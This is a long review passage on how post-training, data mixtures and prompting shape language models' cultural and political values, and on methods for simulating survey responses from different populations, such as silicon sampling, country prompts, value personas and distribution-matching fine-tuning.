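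A base model may also appear neutral because it is not answering the question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave opinion questions to three other base models, which picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Bladon and Bent averaged over both orders, which cancels out this habit but also makes a model that ignores the content of a dispute appear neutral, whatever it learned in pretraining. They accept that post-training might sometimes reveal a preference that was already there, but cite Qwen as evidence against this, because its base version answered in the required format and still showed no preference.

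Favouring a country in a dispute is different from sharing its people's values. Qwen 2.5 7B favoured China in these scenarios, but it was well on the self-expression side of Nguyen and Ahmad's cultural map, far from the traditional picture of Chinese values. A model could defend every action of the Chinese government and still tell a student in Chengdu to ignore her parents and follow her passion.

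### Example answers matter more than ratings

Post-training has several steps, and Bladon and Bent could not tell which one caused the shifts. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested four small Llama and Qwen base models at regular intervals throughout the process. The 550 questions, adapted from prompts that people in many countries had written, covered 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic.

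The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers. Most of the change happened early in this step. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and this probability neared its peak within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic task instructions and answers, hardly changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 0.15.

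The datasets had the same slants. On relevant topics, 72.3% of WildChat's examples were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Their makers wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but the answers they used also contained stances.

The next step, preference training, shows the model pairs of answers and teaches it to prefer the one a rater chose. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods on two popular datasets and report minimal change, which slightly understates their results. On climate change, two of the methods raised support by 0.20 and 0.27, comparable to some of the shifts from example answers. On abortion and immigration, the changes were mostly smaller.

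The researchers suspected that the ratings had little effect because the paired answers usually differed in style or length and rarely in values. To check, they created 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for a position and one against it. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred answers supported it. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, because the method limits how far the model moves from what it learned before. Another method, PPO, which penalises the model for straying from its starting point, still changed almost nothing.

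The common complaint about Californian raters applies when the two answers they compare recommend different things. If both answers give the same advice, and raters in California and Nairobi would both choose the clearer one, the model's values don't depend on which rater the company hired. The people or models that wrote the example answers influence those values more than raters do, at least in small models trained on public datasets. Companies may use preference data with sharper contrasts, which could give raters more influence.

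### What a model makes of a 60/40 mixture

Real datasets contain opinions from many groups in unequal amounts. Liu and colleagues tested how this imbalance affects a model by building datasets with controlled mixtures. They used American poll questions on which the majority answers of two groups differed. The pairs included Democrats and Republicans, as well as groups defined by education and by religion. For each pair, they made 11 datasets, raising the share of examples with the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. They then trained three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on these datasets.

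If *n₁* of a model's answers match the first group's majority and *n₂* match the second group's, its agreement score is

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

With *p* as the first group's share of the training examples, the amplification score is

$$\text{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases} \text{Agr}(p) - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

If 60% of the training examples give the Democratic answer and the trained model gives it 80% of the time, the amplification score is 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2. If the model had given it 60% of the time, like its data, the score would be 0. A negative score means the model leans less strongly than its data, or leans the other way.

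Liu and colleagues compared five sequences of training methods. All began with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Some added DPO, and some added GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and learns from which ones earn more reward than the others. In the longer sequences, every step before the last used a 50/50 dataset. The table shows averages across the three models and three pairs of groups, calculated from the paper's appendix. The averages cover mixtures from 10% to 90%, except 50%, so the highest possible value is 0.25.

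| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Example answers, then DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| Example answers, then GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Example answers, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| Example answers, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |

On reworded training questions, models trained only on example answers and models trained with DPO last exaggerated the majority most. Models trained with GRPO last exaggerated it less, particularly when GRPO followed DPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that it keeps giving the same answer, leaving GRPO no differences in reward to learn from.

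The models mostly exaggerated the data's lean on questions similar to the ones they were trained on. On other questions, they still leaned towards the group with more examples, but generally by less than the data did. A slightly American dataset would therefore not necessarily make a model extremely American on every subject.

Some of the exaggeration comes from scoring only the model's most likely answer. If a model gives one option a probability of 55% and another 45%, this method counts it as choosing the first 100% of the time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, the exaggeration fell for every training sequence, most of all for training on example answers alone, but it did not disappear. Having the models reason before answering brought their answers on the covered questions much closer to the proportions in the data.

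### Undoing a lean, and passing it on

A developer who discovers a political lean in a model may try to train it away. Liu and colleagues started with 11 versions of Llama, whose answers ranged from completely Republican to almost completely Democratic, and trained each one on a second round of example answers. Every version reached equal agreement with both parties at some point between 40% and 60% Democratic examples in the new dataset, however strong its original lean.

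DPO was much less effective. With a balanced dataset, it left the models close to where they had started, and reversing an extreme lean took a clear majority of examples from the other side. With GRPO, some leans remained with every mixture. Training on example answers, then with DPO and then with GRPO, amplified leans the least, but it was also the worst at removing an existing lean in Llama. Four of the 11 Llama versions never reached equal agreement, nor did 5 of the 11 Qwen versions or 8 of the 11 OLMo versions.

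Leans can also spread between models. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues took pairs of teachers with opposite leans and had each answer 5,000 questions from a common-sense test, a general-knowledge exam or a set of school maths problems, none of which was an opinion survey. They then trained student models on the answers and asked the students the opinion questions.

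In every combination of teacher, subject and student, the student taught by the first group's teacher agreed with that group more than the other teacher's student did. This happened even with maths answers and when the student came from a different company's model family. The size of the effect varied. Ordinary teachers may pass on less, because the researchers had deliberately made the teachers in this experiment differ.

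If ordinary teacher models also pass on their biases, the effects could be widespread, because so much post-training data comes from a few American models. WildChat consists of conversations with GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 supplied the ratings for three of Ryan's chat models and wrote example answers for the Arabic-focused AceGPT. A company in Riyadh or Hangzhou that uses OpenAI's models to prepare data could import some of OpenAI's choices, even if nobody there prefers them. Nobody has yet tested whether models pass on cultural values this way. Liu and colleagues studied only American groups, so it would be useful to repeat their experiment with, for example, Jordanian and American answers.

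### Does "inherited from the data" hold?

Bladon and Bent's experiment compared two stages of training that both use data, although their title contrasts humans with data. Post-training data includes example answers, comparisons and the material used to train reward models. People choose this data, and other models write a growing share of it. In that broad sense, a model inherits its values from data. The experiments by Bhatia's and Liu's teams show this more directly than any study of web text, because the teams changed the data and saw the answers change.

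A model's values seem to come from post-training as well as from web text. Ordinary instruction datasets moved the same base model in different directions within a few hundred or a few thousand steps. The training method also matters. Liu and colleagues trained models on the same mixtures with different methods, and some models nearly reproduced the imbalance in the data while others exaggerated it.

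Pretraining may still affect a model's values. Starling kept its base model's ranking of countries despite being trained with a reward model whose preferences were very American, and base models answer surveys too poorly to establish that they start out neutral. Plausibly, pretraining teaches a model many outlooks, and post-training mostly selects the one it expresses by default. To test this, researchers would have to pretrain similar models on different mixtures of text and then give them identical post-training, which none of these studies did. As a more modest next step, Bladon and Bent suggest testing models like OLMo, whose developers release versions from each training stage.

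If a developer wants an assistant to give better advice in Kenya, training it on a few thousand well-chosen example answers would probably change its default advice more than training it on a larger crawl of Kenyan websites. The assistant would still need the websites for information about Kenyan families, employers and churches.

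## Asking a general model to answer for another population

The easiest remedy for a model's Western lean is to change the prompt, which requires no training. A researcher who wants Jordanian answers tells an ordinary model to answer as a Jordanian, or asks it what Jordanians would say. This can only work if the model has learned enough about Jordanians from its training text and the prompt brings out what it learned.

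### Silicon sampling

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out of One, Many* that GPT-3 has many biases rather than one, because it learned from the writing of many groups, and that a suitable prompt can select among them. In their method, called silicon sampling, the researcher writes a short first-person backstory for each simulated respondent, with details such as age, race and political party, and the model continues it with an answer to a survey question.

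The choice of backstories also corrects for some groups writing more of the web than others. If *b* is a backstory, the simulated share of people giving an answer is

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_b P_{\text{model}}(\text{answer} \mid b)\; P_{\text{population}}(b)$$

The model predicts how each group would answer, and a census or survey gives each group's share of the population. If young men wrote half of the training text but make up a tenth of the population, they get a tenth of the backstories used to prompt the model. This weighting doesn't help if the model is wrong about what young men think.

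GPT-3 reproduced patterns of attitudes in American surveys such as the National Election Studies, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). But models' answers tend to resemble Americans' anyway, and even for Americans the result depends on the set-up. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examines one of Argyle's studies, which compared how strongly people's characteristics and answers go together in human and simulated data. The correlation between the human and simulated associations ranged from .23 to .84, depending on which of several reasonable choices a researcher made. In a separate test with two psychological scales, a set-up that did well on one feature of the data, such as the ranking of participants, generally did no better than other set-ups on another, such as the spread of answers, so researchers can't assume that one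 good set-up will work for everything.

The problem persists in newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares a quick and a slow way of using GPT-5.4 to simulate an understudied national population. The quick way was at least as good, but the results of both diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

### Naming the country

Tao and colleagues gave five GPT models a simpler instruction, which was to answer as an average human being born and living in a particular country. They repeated this for 107 countries and territories. The table shows the average distance between the models' answers and each country's position on the cultural map.

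| Model | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

For the three later models, naming the country brought the answers closer for 71% to 81% of countries and cut the average distance by more than a third. With GPT-4o, it lowered the distance for Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, but raised it for Finland from 0.20 to 2.43, for Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48 and for Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. The distances alone don't show whether the model exaggerated Finnish values or moved away from them.

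In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, a program rewrites the instruction to try to reduce the distance on the map. The rewritten prompts beat the handwritten ones in most settings. The program needs human survey results as a target, and a prompt tuned to ten questions may not help with other questions.

Country labels also made a large difference in a simulation of the European Social Survey that *Answering the persona, not the person* describes. Adding them raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Even then, the simulated averages accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between countries on a typical question.

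A model given a persona that doesn't name a country still tends to give Western answers. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) told five models to answer as an average person in each of 234 jobs. Answers were more secular for accountants and auditors, and more self-expressive for designers and therapists, but most fields of work stayed on the self-expression side of the cultural map, near Protestant Europe. A company that asks a model to simulate "a nurse" may therefore get answers that reflect roughly Dutch or Swedish values.

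A model can also give a correct answer for a bad reason. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from a given country would respond, its answers could move closer to that country's poll results while its explanations relied on stereotypes. A model that predicts a Russian woman opposes divorce because "Russians are traditional" may be right about the average, but it will make the same prediction for a divorced lawyer in Moscow.

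### Four wordings of one question

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether the form of the request matters. They gave 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, for 13 pairs of a language and a country. Take the question of how important God is in your life, asked for Kenya in English. The four wordings were:

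- **Language only:** the question with no country mentioned.
- **User's country:** "I am from Kenya", followed by the question.
- **Persona:** "Answer as if you are from Kenya."
- **Forecast:** "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"

The first two wordings are requests for the model's own answer, so a model that ignores "I am from Kenya" has not necessarily failed. The persona and the forecast both require a guess about Kenyans, and one might expect the same guess from both.

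Wedgwood and colleagues measured the gap between a model's answer and the survey's response distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *B* be the model's answer in English with no country, *R* its answer to one of the four wordings, *H* the human distribution and *d* the distance between an answer and that distribution. The improvement is then

$$\text{improvement} = d(B,H) - d(R,H)$$

For GPT-5.4, the forecast wording reduced the gap from 0.343 to 0.270, an improvement of 0.073. A negative figure in the table means the model's answers moved further from those of the country's people.

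| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast | Gap left after forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.283 |

Translating the question changed the models' answers but brought them little or no closer to local opinion. Forecasting worked best for every model except Claude, which gained about as much from being told the user's country. Claude's small starting gap of 0.312 doesn't fully explain its small gains, since Qwen started at 0.317 and ended closer to local opinion than Claude did. Gemini improved most but still ended about level with Claude. Its score also covers a more selective set, because it gave no usable answer to 21% of the forecast questions.

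The remaining gaps look worse than they are because the study collected only one response for each combination of question, language-country pair, wording and model (21,008 in total), and one answer can't match a divided population. If Kenyans split 40/30/20/10 across four ordered options, even the best single answer leaves a gap of 0.27. Some of the remaining gap therefore reflects disagreement among the people surveyed, and the scores don't show whether the models could predict that disagreement.

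The forecast prompt also had a flaw. Every prompt ended by telling the model, if unsure, to choose the option that best matched "your view", even though the forecasting task was to predict someone else's. Removing that instruction might improve the forecasts, especially for a model that takes it literally.

### Which countries and topics improve

The forecast wording helped most for Jordan in GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen, and it also worked well for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. It helped little for Britain, Canada and the United States. GPT-5.4 improved by only 0.010 for Britain, and Qwen got worse for all three. This fits what happened to Jordan and Finland on the cultural map. Naming a country helps when its people are far from the model's default, but a model can easily overcorrect when they are close to it.

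Religion was the easiest topic to predict. GPT-5.4's forecasts improved by 0.187 on questions about religion and science, and by 0.111 on those about work and economic fairness. Trust in institutions, the fairness of elections, corruption and some questions about democracy remained hard to predict. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. It also predicted that Argentinians and Colombians would be more optimistic about science than average, but they are less optimistic.

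One plausible reason is that many texts mention that Jordanians are religious and Swedes mostly are not, while confidence in a country's courts or police depends on recent events that outsiders seldom write about. Firms and governments probably have more use for forecasts of that kind of confidence, because they can already guess how religious a country is.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tried three models built for particular languages. On Arabic questions, Jais-2-8B's forecasts were 0.022 further from local opinion than its default answers, while the four general models improved by 0.036 to 0.121. A Russian model from Yandex also gained less than all four, and a Hindi model, Airavata, roughly matched Claude but trailed the others. The comparison suggests that a model's capability matters more than its developer's location for predicting Jordanian opinion. It doesn't show that local training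 is useless, because the local models were much smaller.

### Estimating morals in 48 countries

Forecasting also produces systematic errors. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked GPT models how the average person in each of 48 countries would rate statements about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (the idea that rewards should match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. According to Dolan, they compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people. The models overestimated overall moral concern in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

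That is consistent with the large gains for Jordan and Egypt in Wedgwood's study, because a prompt can improve on the default most for one country and still leave that country with the largest error. The topics also differ. Religiosity is easy for models to estimate, but their estimates of purity, which has much to do with sanctity, were too low in most countries.

Some of the error may come from how people use rating scales. People in some countries choose high ratings more readily whatever the statement says, and a model that didn't account for this would underestimate every moral concern there. But this can't explain why the models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. The human sample came from online surveys, so it may also be better educated and more internationally connected than the average person the models had to describe.

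The pattern held in several further checks that Dolan describes. Zewail and colleagues surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries, using local languages such as Arabic and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western people. The result was the same under a different theory of morality, tested with data from 63 countries. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) also reports that models understate the moral differences between countries. Zewail concludes in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models.

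Most of the main results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though the team also tested Llama and Gemini models. GPT-5.4 may well do better, which would be easy to check.

### Synthetic players from small societies

A longer description might help where a country's name is not enough. *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, by González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, tested this on six small-scale societies, including the Hadza and the Tsimane, whose behaviour in economic games helped inspire the term WEIRD. A program searched the web for each society's characteristics, and Claude 3 Opus turned the most relevant passages into a cultural profile. GPT-3.5 then played the games as a representative member of that society, making each decision 100 times.

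Some of the differences matched fieldwork. In the ultimatum game, the synthetic Hadza refused low offers more often than the synthetic Tsimane or Machiguenga did, as real Hadza do. But in most of the synthetic societies, the most common offer was 60% of the money, higher than real players usually offered, and players refused many offers. Fieldworkers saw no refusals among the Tsimane or the Aché of Paraguay.

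Nobody has published such experiments with the Yanomami of the Amazon, so a model's simulation of them could in principle make a real prediction. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give, González Bonorino and colleagues presented the simulated player with each split from 0% to 100% in turn. It agreed to only 4 of 1,100 proposals. The researchers suggest that the Yanomami might see gifts to strangers as creating unwanted obligations. But a dictator has to choose some split, even if it is to give nothing, so rejecting nearly all of them is closer to refusing to play than to predicting what Yanomami players would do.

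The matches with fieldwork are also weak evidence because, as González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge, the models may have been trained on the published results. They propose the much better test of simulating a society before anyone runs the experiment there. They present the method as a way to pilot studies and generate hypotheses. It seems reasonable for that, since a pilot can reveal confusing instructions even if it doesn't predict anyone's behaviour.

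### Personas made from real answers

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, from May 2026, starts with people's survey answers instead of a label or a description. To simulate Moldova, the researchers take real Moldovan respondents and turn each one's answers to the cultural map's ten questions into sentences beginning with "You". The model reads one person's sentences and gives a probability for each answer *r* to a new question *q*. Averaging over *N* such personas *π* gives the forecast for the country:

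$$P(r \mid q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(r \mid q, \pi_n)$$

The researchers also hedged the sentences to keep the model from jumping to conclusions, such as assuming that a person who disapproves of homosexuality is conservative about everything. The forecasts were worse without the hedges.

The tests covered 12 models and 35 other survey questions in ten populations, nine of which lie at the outer edge of the cultural map. Value personas had smaller errors than country prompts or demographic personas for most combinations of model and population, and the gains were largest in places such as Ghana, where the other methods did badly. Adding nationality to the value personas made only a modest difference, so the ten answers seem to provide much of the information the model would otherwise infer from nationality.

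Some of the new questions are similar to the ten that the personas already answer. Knowing how important God is to someone makes it easy to guess whether they attend services, and someone who has signed a petition is more likely to join a demonstration. These similarities can't explain all of the improvement, since it extended to most of the questions, but a harder test would use questions on topics less related to the original ten.

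Even with these personas, the simulated answers varied much less than real ones. The usual fix is to raise the temperature *T*, a setting that makes a model's less likely answers more likely. On an ordered scale this tends to drag the average towards the middle. The researchers therefore added a second term that restores it. If *pₖ* is the model's probability for option *k* and *rₖ* is that option's number on the scale, the calibrated probability is

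$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}, \qquad \text{with } \beta \text{ chosen so that } \sum_k r_k q_k = \sum_k r_k p_k$$

Here is a made-up example on a five-point scale, with *T* = 2:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 1% | 4% | 10% | 65% | 20% | 3.99 |
| Higher temperature only | 5% | 11% | 17% | 43% | 24% | 3.70 |
| Calibrated | 2% | 6% | 13% | 45% | 33% | 3.99 |

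The researchers chose *T* for each question using people's answers to the other questions. This calibration increased the variety in the simulated answers, bringing it much closer to that in the real ones, but it did not change the average.

The method is more expensive than it looks because it needs individual survey records from the target population. It can extend an existing survey to new questions but can't replace the survey.

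### Misportrayed and flattened groups

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) object to any simulation of people based on their identities. Online text rarely states who wrote it, and a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from a sighted person writing about blind people. A model told to speak as a blind person may therefore produce what sighted people imagine blind people would say. GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, began its opinion on immigration by mentioning "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

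To test this, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 American identities. Some participants wrote as themselves, and others imagined belonging to a different group. The researchers then checked which set of texts the models' answers resembled more, using six measures and four models from 2023, for a total of 24 comparisons per group. When the question was what it is like to belong to the group, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders' texts in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Many other groups showed no consistent effect, and there was no consistent effect when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

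For every group, the models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 attempts, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five possible positions. Raising GPT-4's temperature turned its answers into gibberish before they varied as much as people's.

Wang and colleagues blame flattening on the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the likeliest answer, and so they expect it to persist in newer models. This part of their argument is doubtful. The standard training loss is

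$$L = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

where *p* is the true distribution of continuations and *q* is the model's. It is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If 60% of writers say yes and 40% say no, a model minimises its loss by predicting 60/40, and always predicting yes would cost it heavily. Post-training is a likelier cause of much of the flattening. Whatever the cause, their observation has held up, since the value-persona researchers found too little variety in 2026 models as well.

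Country prompts do little to meet either objection. They rely on whatever the training text associates with the country's name, and Tao's version asks for an average person, which excludes variety. Forecasting at least presents its answers as an outsider's estimates. Researchers could also use it to represent disagreement by asking for percentages instead of one answer, but Zewail's results suggest that the estimates would still be skewed for many non-Western countries.

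The same problem is clearer with the synthetic players. Their profiles come from sources such as Wikipedia and National Geographic, which González Bonorino and colleagues say are mostly written by WEIRD writers. Simulating one representative Hadza player 100 times measures the randomness in GPT-3.5's answers, not how much the Hadza differ from one another.

Value personas come closest to an answer, because members of the group supplied the information and each persona reflects a different person. They also rely less on identity labels, which Wang and colleagues worry can make group differences seem innate. But calibration corrects only how varied the answers are, not who gives which answer. A simulation of Ghana could match the country's overall split on divorce while swapping the views of older and younger women. A simulated interview could also still sound like a foreigner's idea of Ghana.

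Value personas are not available for peoples nobody has surveyed, such as the Yanomami. The only remaining methods depend on what outsiders have written about them.

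## Training models on survey answers and ratings from many populations

Developers can train a model on how people in many populations answered surveys, or on which chatbot answers they preferred, instead of relying on prompts. Training takes much more data than prompting, but the data come from the people concerned.

### From a survey question to a loss

Two teams developed nearly the same training method at the same time. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used American opinion polls. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used the World Values Survey. Both train a model to predict a whole response distribution, in four steps:

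1. **The group and the question go in.** One of Suh's prompts describes someone living in the southern United States. It asks how likely it is these days that a woman will miss out on a job or promotion that goes to an equally or less qualified man. The options run from A, "very likely", to D, "very unlikely", with E for people who refused to answer.
2. **The option probabilities come out.** A language model gives every possible next word a probability. The program looks only at the letters A to E and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
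3. **The program compares them with the survey.** The poll shows what share of Southerners chose each option.
4. **Training reduces the difference.** The program adjusts the model slightly and moves on to the next pair of group and question.

If *zᵢ* is the model's raw score for option *i*, its predicted share *Q* is

$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human shares *P* and the predicted shares:

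$$L = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The loss is zero only when the predicted and actual distributions are identical. Suppose 60% of a group says yes and 40% says no. A model that predicts 75/25 has a loss of about 0.05, while one that predicts 99/1 has a loss of about 1.18, more than 20 times as much. Nearly ruling out an answer that many people give therefore produces a large loss.

Both teams used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller number of added ones.

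### SubPOP and American opinion

Suh's team built SubPOP, a dataset with 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its response distribution. The 3,229 training questions come from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. The other 133 come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, and are used only for testing. The team also tested its models on OpinionQA, an older set of about 500 Pew questions, and kept the polls those questions came from out of the training data.

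The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers for 22 American groups. "Best prompt" is each model's best result without training.

| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, trained | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
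| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

On OpinionQA, predicting an equal share for every option gives a distance of 0.178 from the real answers, so prompting Llama 2 7B was barely better than knowing nothing about the group. A random resample of the real respondents gives a distance of 0.031, and no model could be expected to do much better. The paper reports a 32% to 46% reduction in distance on OpinionQA, but the figures in its table work out to 32% to 40%. The trained models are still about three times as far from the real answers as the resample is.

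Training also helped with groups that were not in the data. SubPOP's training set has no groups defined by age, yet training Llama 2 7B on it closed 38% to 55% of the gap between prompting and the resampling floor for four age groups. That is about the same as for the 22 groups in the training set.

A model could do much of this by learning how Americans in general answer polls, while ignoring the group named in the prompt. To check, Suh and colleagues compared each education group's real answers with the model's predictions for every other education group. If the model uses the group in the prompt, its error should grow as that group's education level gets further from the respondents' real one, so predictions for postgraduates should fit high-school dropouts worst. Only the trained model showed this pattern, even though its training data covered just two of the six education levels.

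More data would help, but slowly, since a quarter of the training set already gave 72% to 78% of the full improvement. Suh's team extrapolates that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07. With as many data points per question as SubPOP, that is about 80,000 questions, and probably few countries outside the United States have polls close to that scale.

### New countries, new questions and the wrong country

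SubPOP can't show whether the method works for Kenya. Cao's team trained seven models on 150 questions from the World Values Survey in 46 countries. They held out eight African countries, a set of 11 countries with medium GDP, and a block of mostly political questions. Their main score, one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

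As a control, they also replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one. A model asked about Kenya might thus see the name of Sweden, while the researchers still scored its prediction against Kenyan answers. These are the results for the chat version of Llama 3 8B:

| Test | Prompted | Trained | Trained, wrong country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
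| African countries, training questions | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| Medium-GDP countries, training questions | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.833 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.764 |
| Average | 0.613 | 0.823 | 0.786 |

This model predicted answers much better for new countries than for new questions. That makes sense, because answers from 46 countries provide a decent first guess for the forty-seventh, while a new question offers no such starting point. This is a limitation, because forecasters usually need predictions for questions that nobody has asked yet.

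The last column shows that even with the wrong country in the prompt, the trained model kept about four-fifths of its improvement over prompting. Averaged over all seven models, the score rose from 0.707 to 0.816 with training, and was still 0.789 with the wrong country. The paper's text describes the drop from 0.816 to 0.789 as 16.7%, but its table implies about 3%. So these models mostly learned how people tend to answer surveys, and to a lesser extent how particular countries differ.

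Two facts weaken that conclusion. First, countries often resemble each other, so even a model that predicted every country's answers perfectly would lose only part of its score when given the wrong country's name. Second, the chat version of Llama 3 had a lot of room to improve at the task in general, regardless of country. The base version scored 0.765 before training. After training, it scored 0.812 with the right country and 0.787 with the wrong one, so about half of its smaller gain depended on the country.

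Still, the country signal is weak. When Cao's team shuffled the answer options, the chat version's average fell from 0.823 to 0.782, a change as large as the effect of naming the wrong country. Cao and colleagues call the effect of option order small, and it is small compared with the effect of training.

The training did raise the same model's score on a different survey, Pew's international polls, from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten countries from the training set and by almost as much for the medium-GDP ones.

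*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) distinguishes this kind of forecasting from an easier task, in which researchers collect a few answers to the new question, train the model on them, and then estimate the rest. That may be the more sensible use of the technique where some fieldwork is possible, since answers to new questions are hard to predict.

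Training on one topic seems to help more with another when people's views on the two are closely correlated. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small Llama model on OpinionQA and cut its average distance on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13. The benefit carried over between related subjects, such as politics and trust in institutions, but was weaker elsewhere. Jo also trained the model on *Family Feud*, a game show whose contestants guess how 100 people answered prompts such as "name something people read besides books". The model got better at guessing but lost much of its ability to write creatively. A developer would probably do best to keep a survey forecaster separate from the assistant that people talk to.

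### Why the majority answer wins

Models trained on individual answers instead of shares provide the clearest example of what can go wrong. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on answers to 31 World Values Survey questions from 20 people in each of 14 countries. The models then had to answer as other respondents from the same countries, given each person's age, sex, region, class, education and marital status. They earned points for matching the person's actual answer, with partial credit for near misses on ordered scales.

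Training raised the match between the models' answers and real people's by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but it also made the models' answers vary much less from country to country. The study's diversity score is the average difference, on a scale of 0 to 100, between the answers of two personas from different countries. Real people score 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and between 0.5 and 10.6 after it.

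One of the questions asks how often people attend religious services. It has seven options, and the most popular, with 39% of people, is the last. Consider two ways to guess what each person said. One program always picks the top option. The other picks at random according to the true shares *P*, so its crowd of simulated people looks just like the real crowd. Their expected hit rates are

$$\text{top option: } \max_r P(r) = 0.39 \qquad\qquad \text{true shares: } \sum_r P(r)^2 \approx 0.21$$

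The second figure assumes that the other six options split the remaining 61% equally, but no other split would raise it to 0.39. The program that reproduces the population perfectly gets the worse score because its simulated churchgoers rarely match the actual ones. Selecting models by how often they match individuals therefore favours those that ignore minorities.

This explains the religious services result well, but not every result in the study. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of the human sample said "somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models said "not very much" every time. Zhang, Xu and Zhang interpret this as the models defaulting to a middle option close to many people's answers. But when more than half of people choose one option, that option also gets the best score under partial credit, so the models were wrong to answer "not very much".

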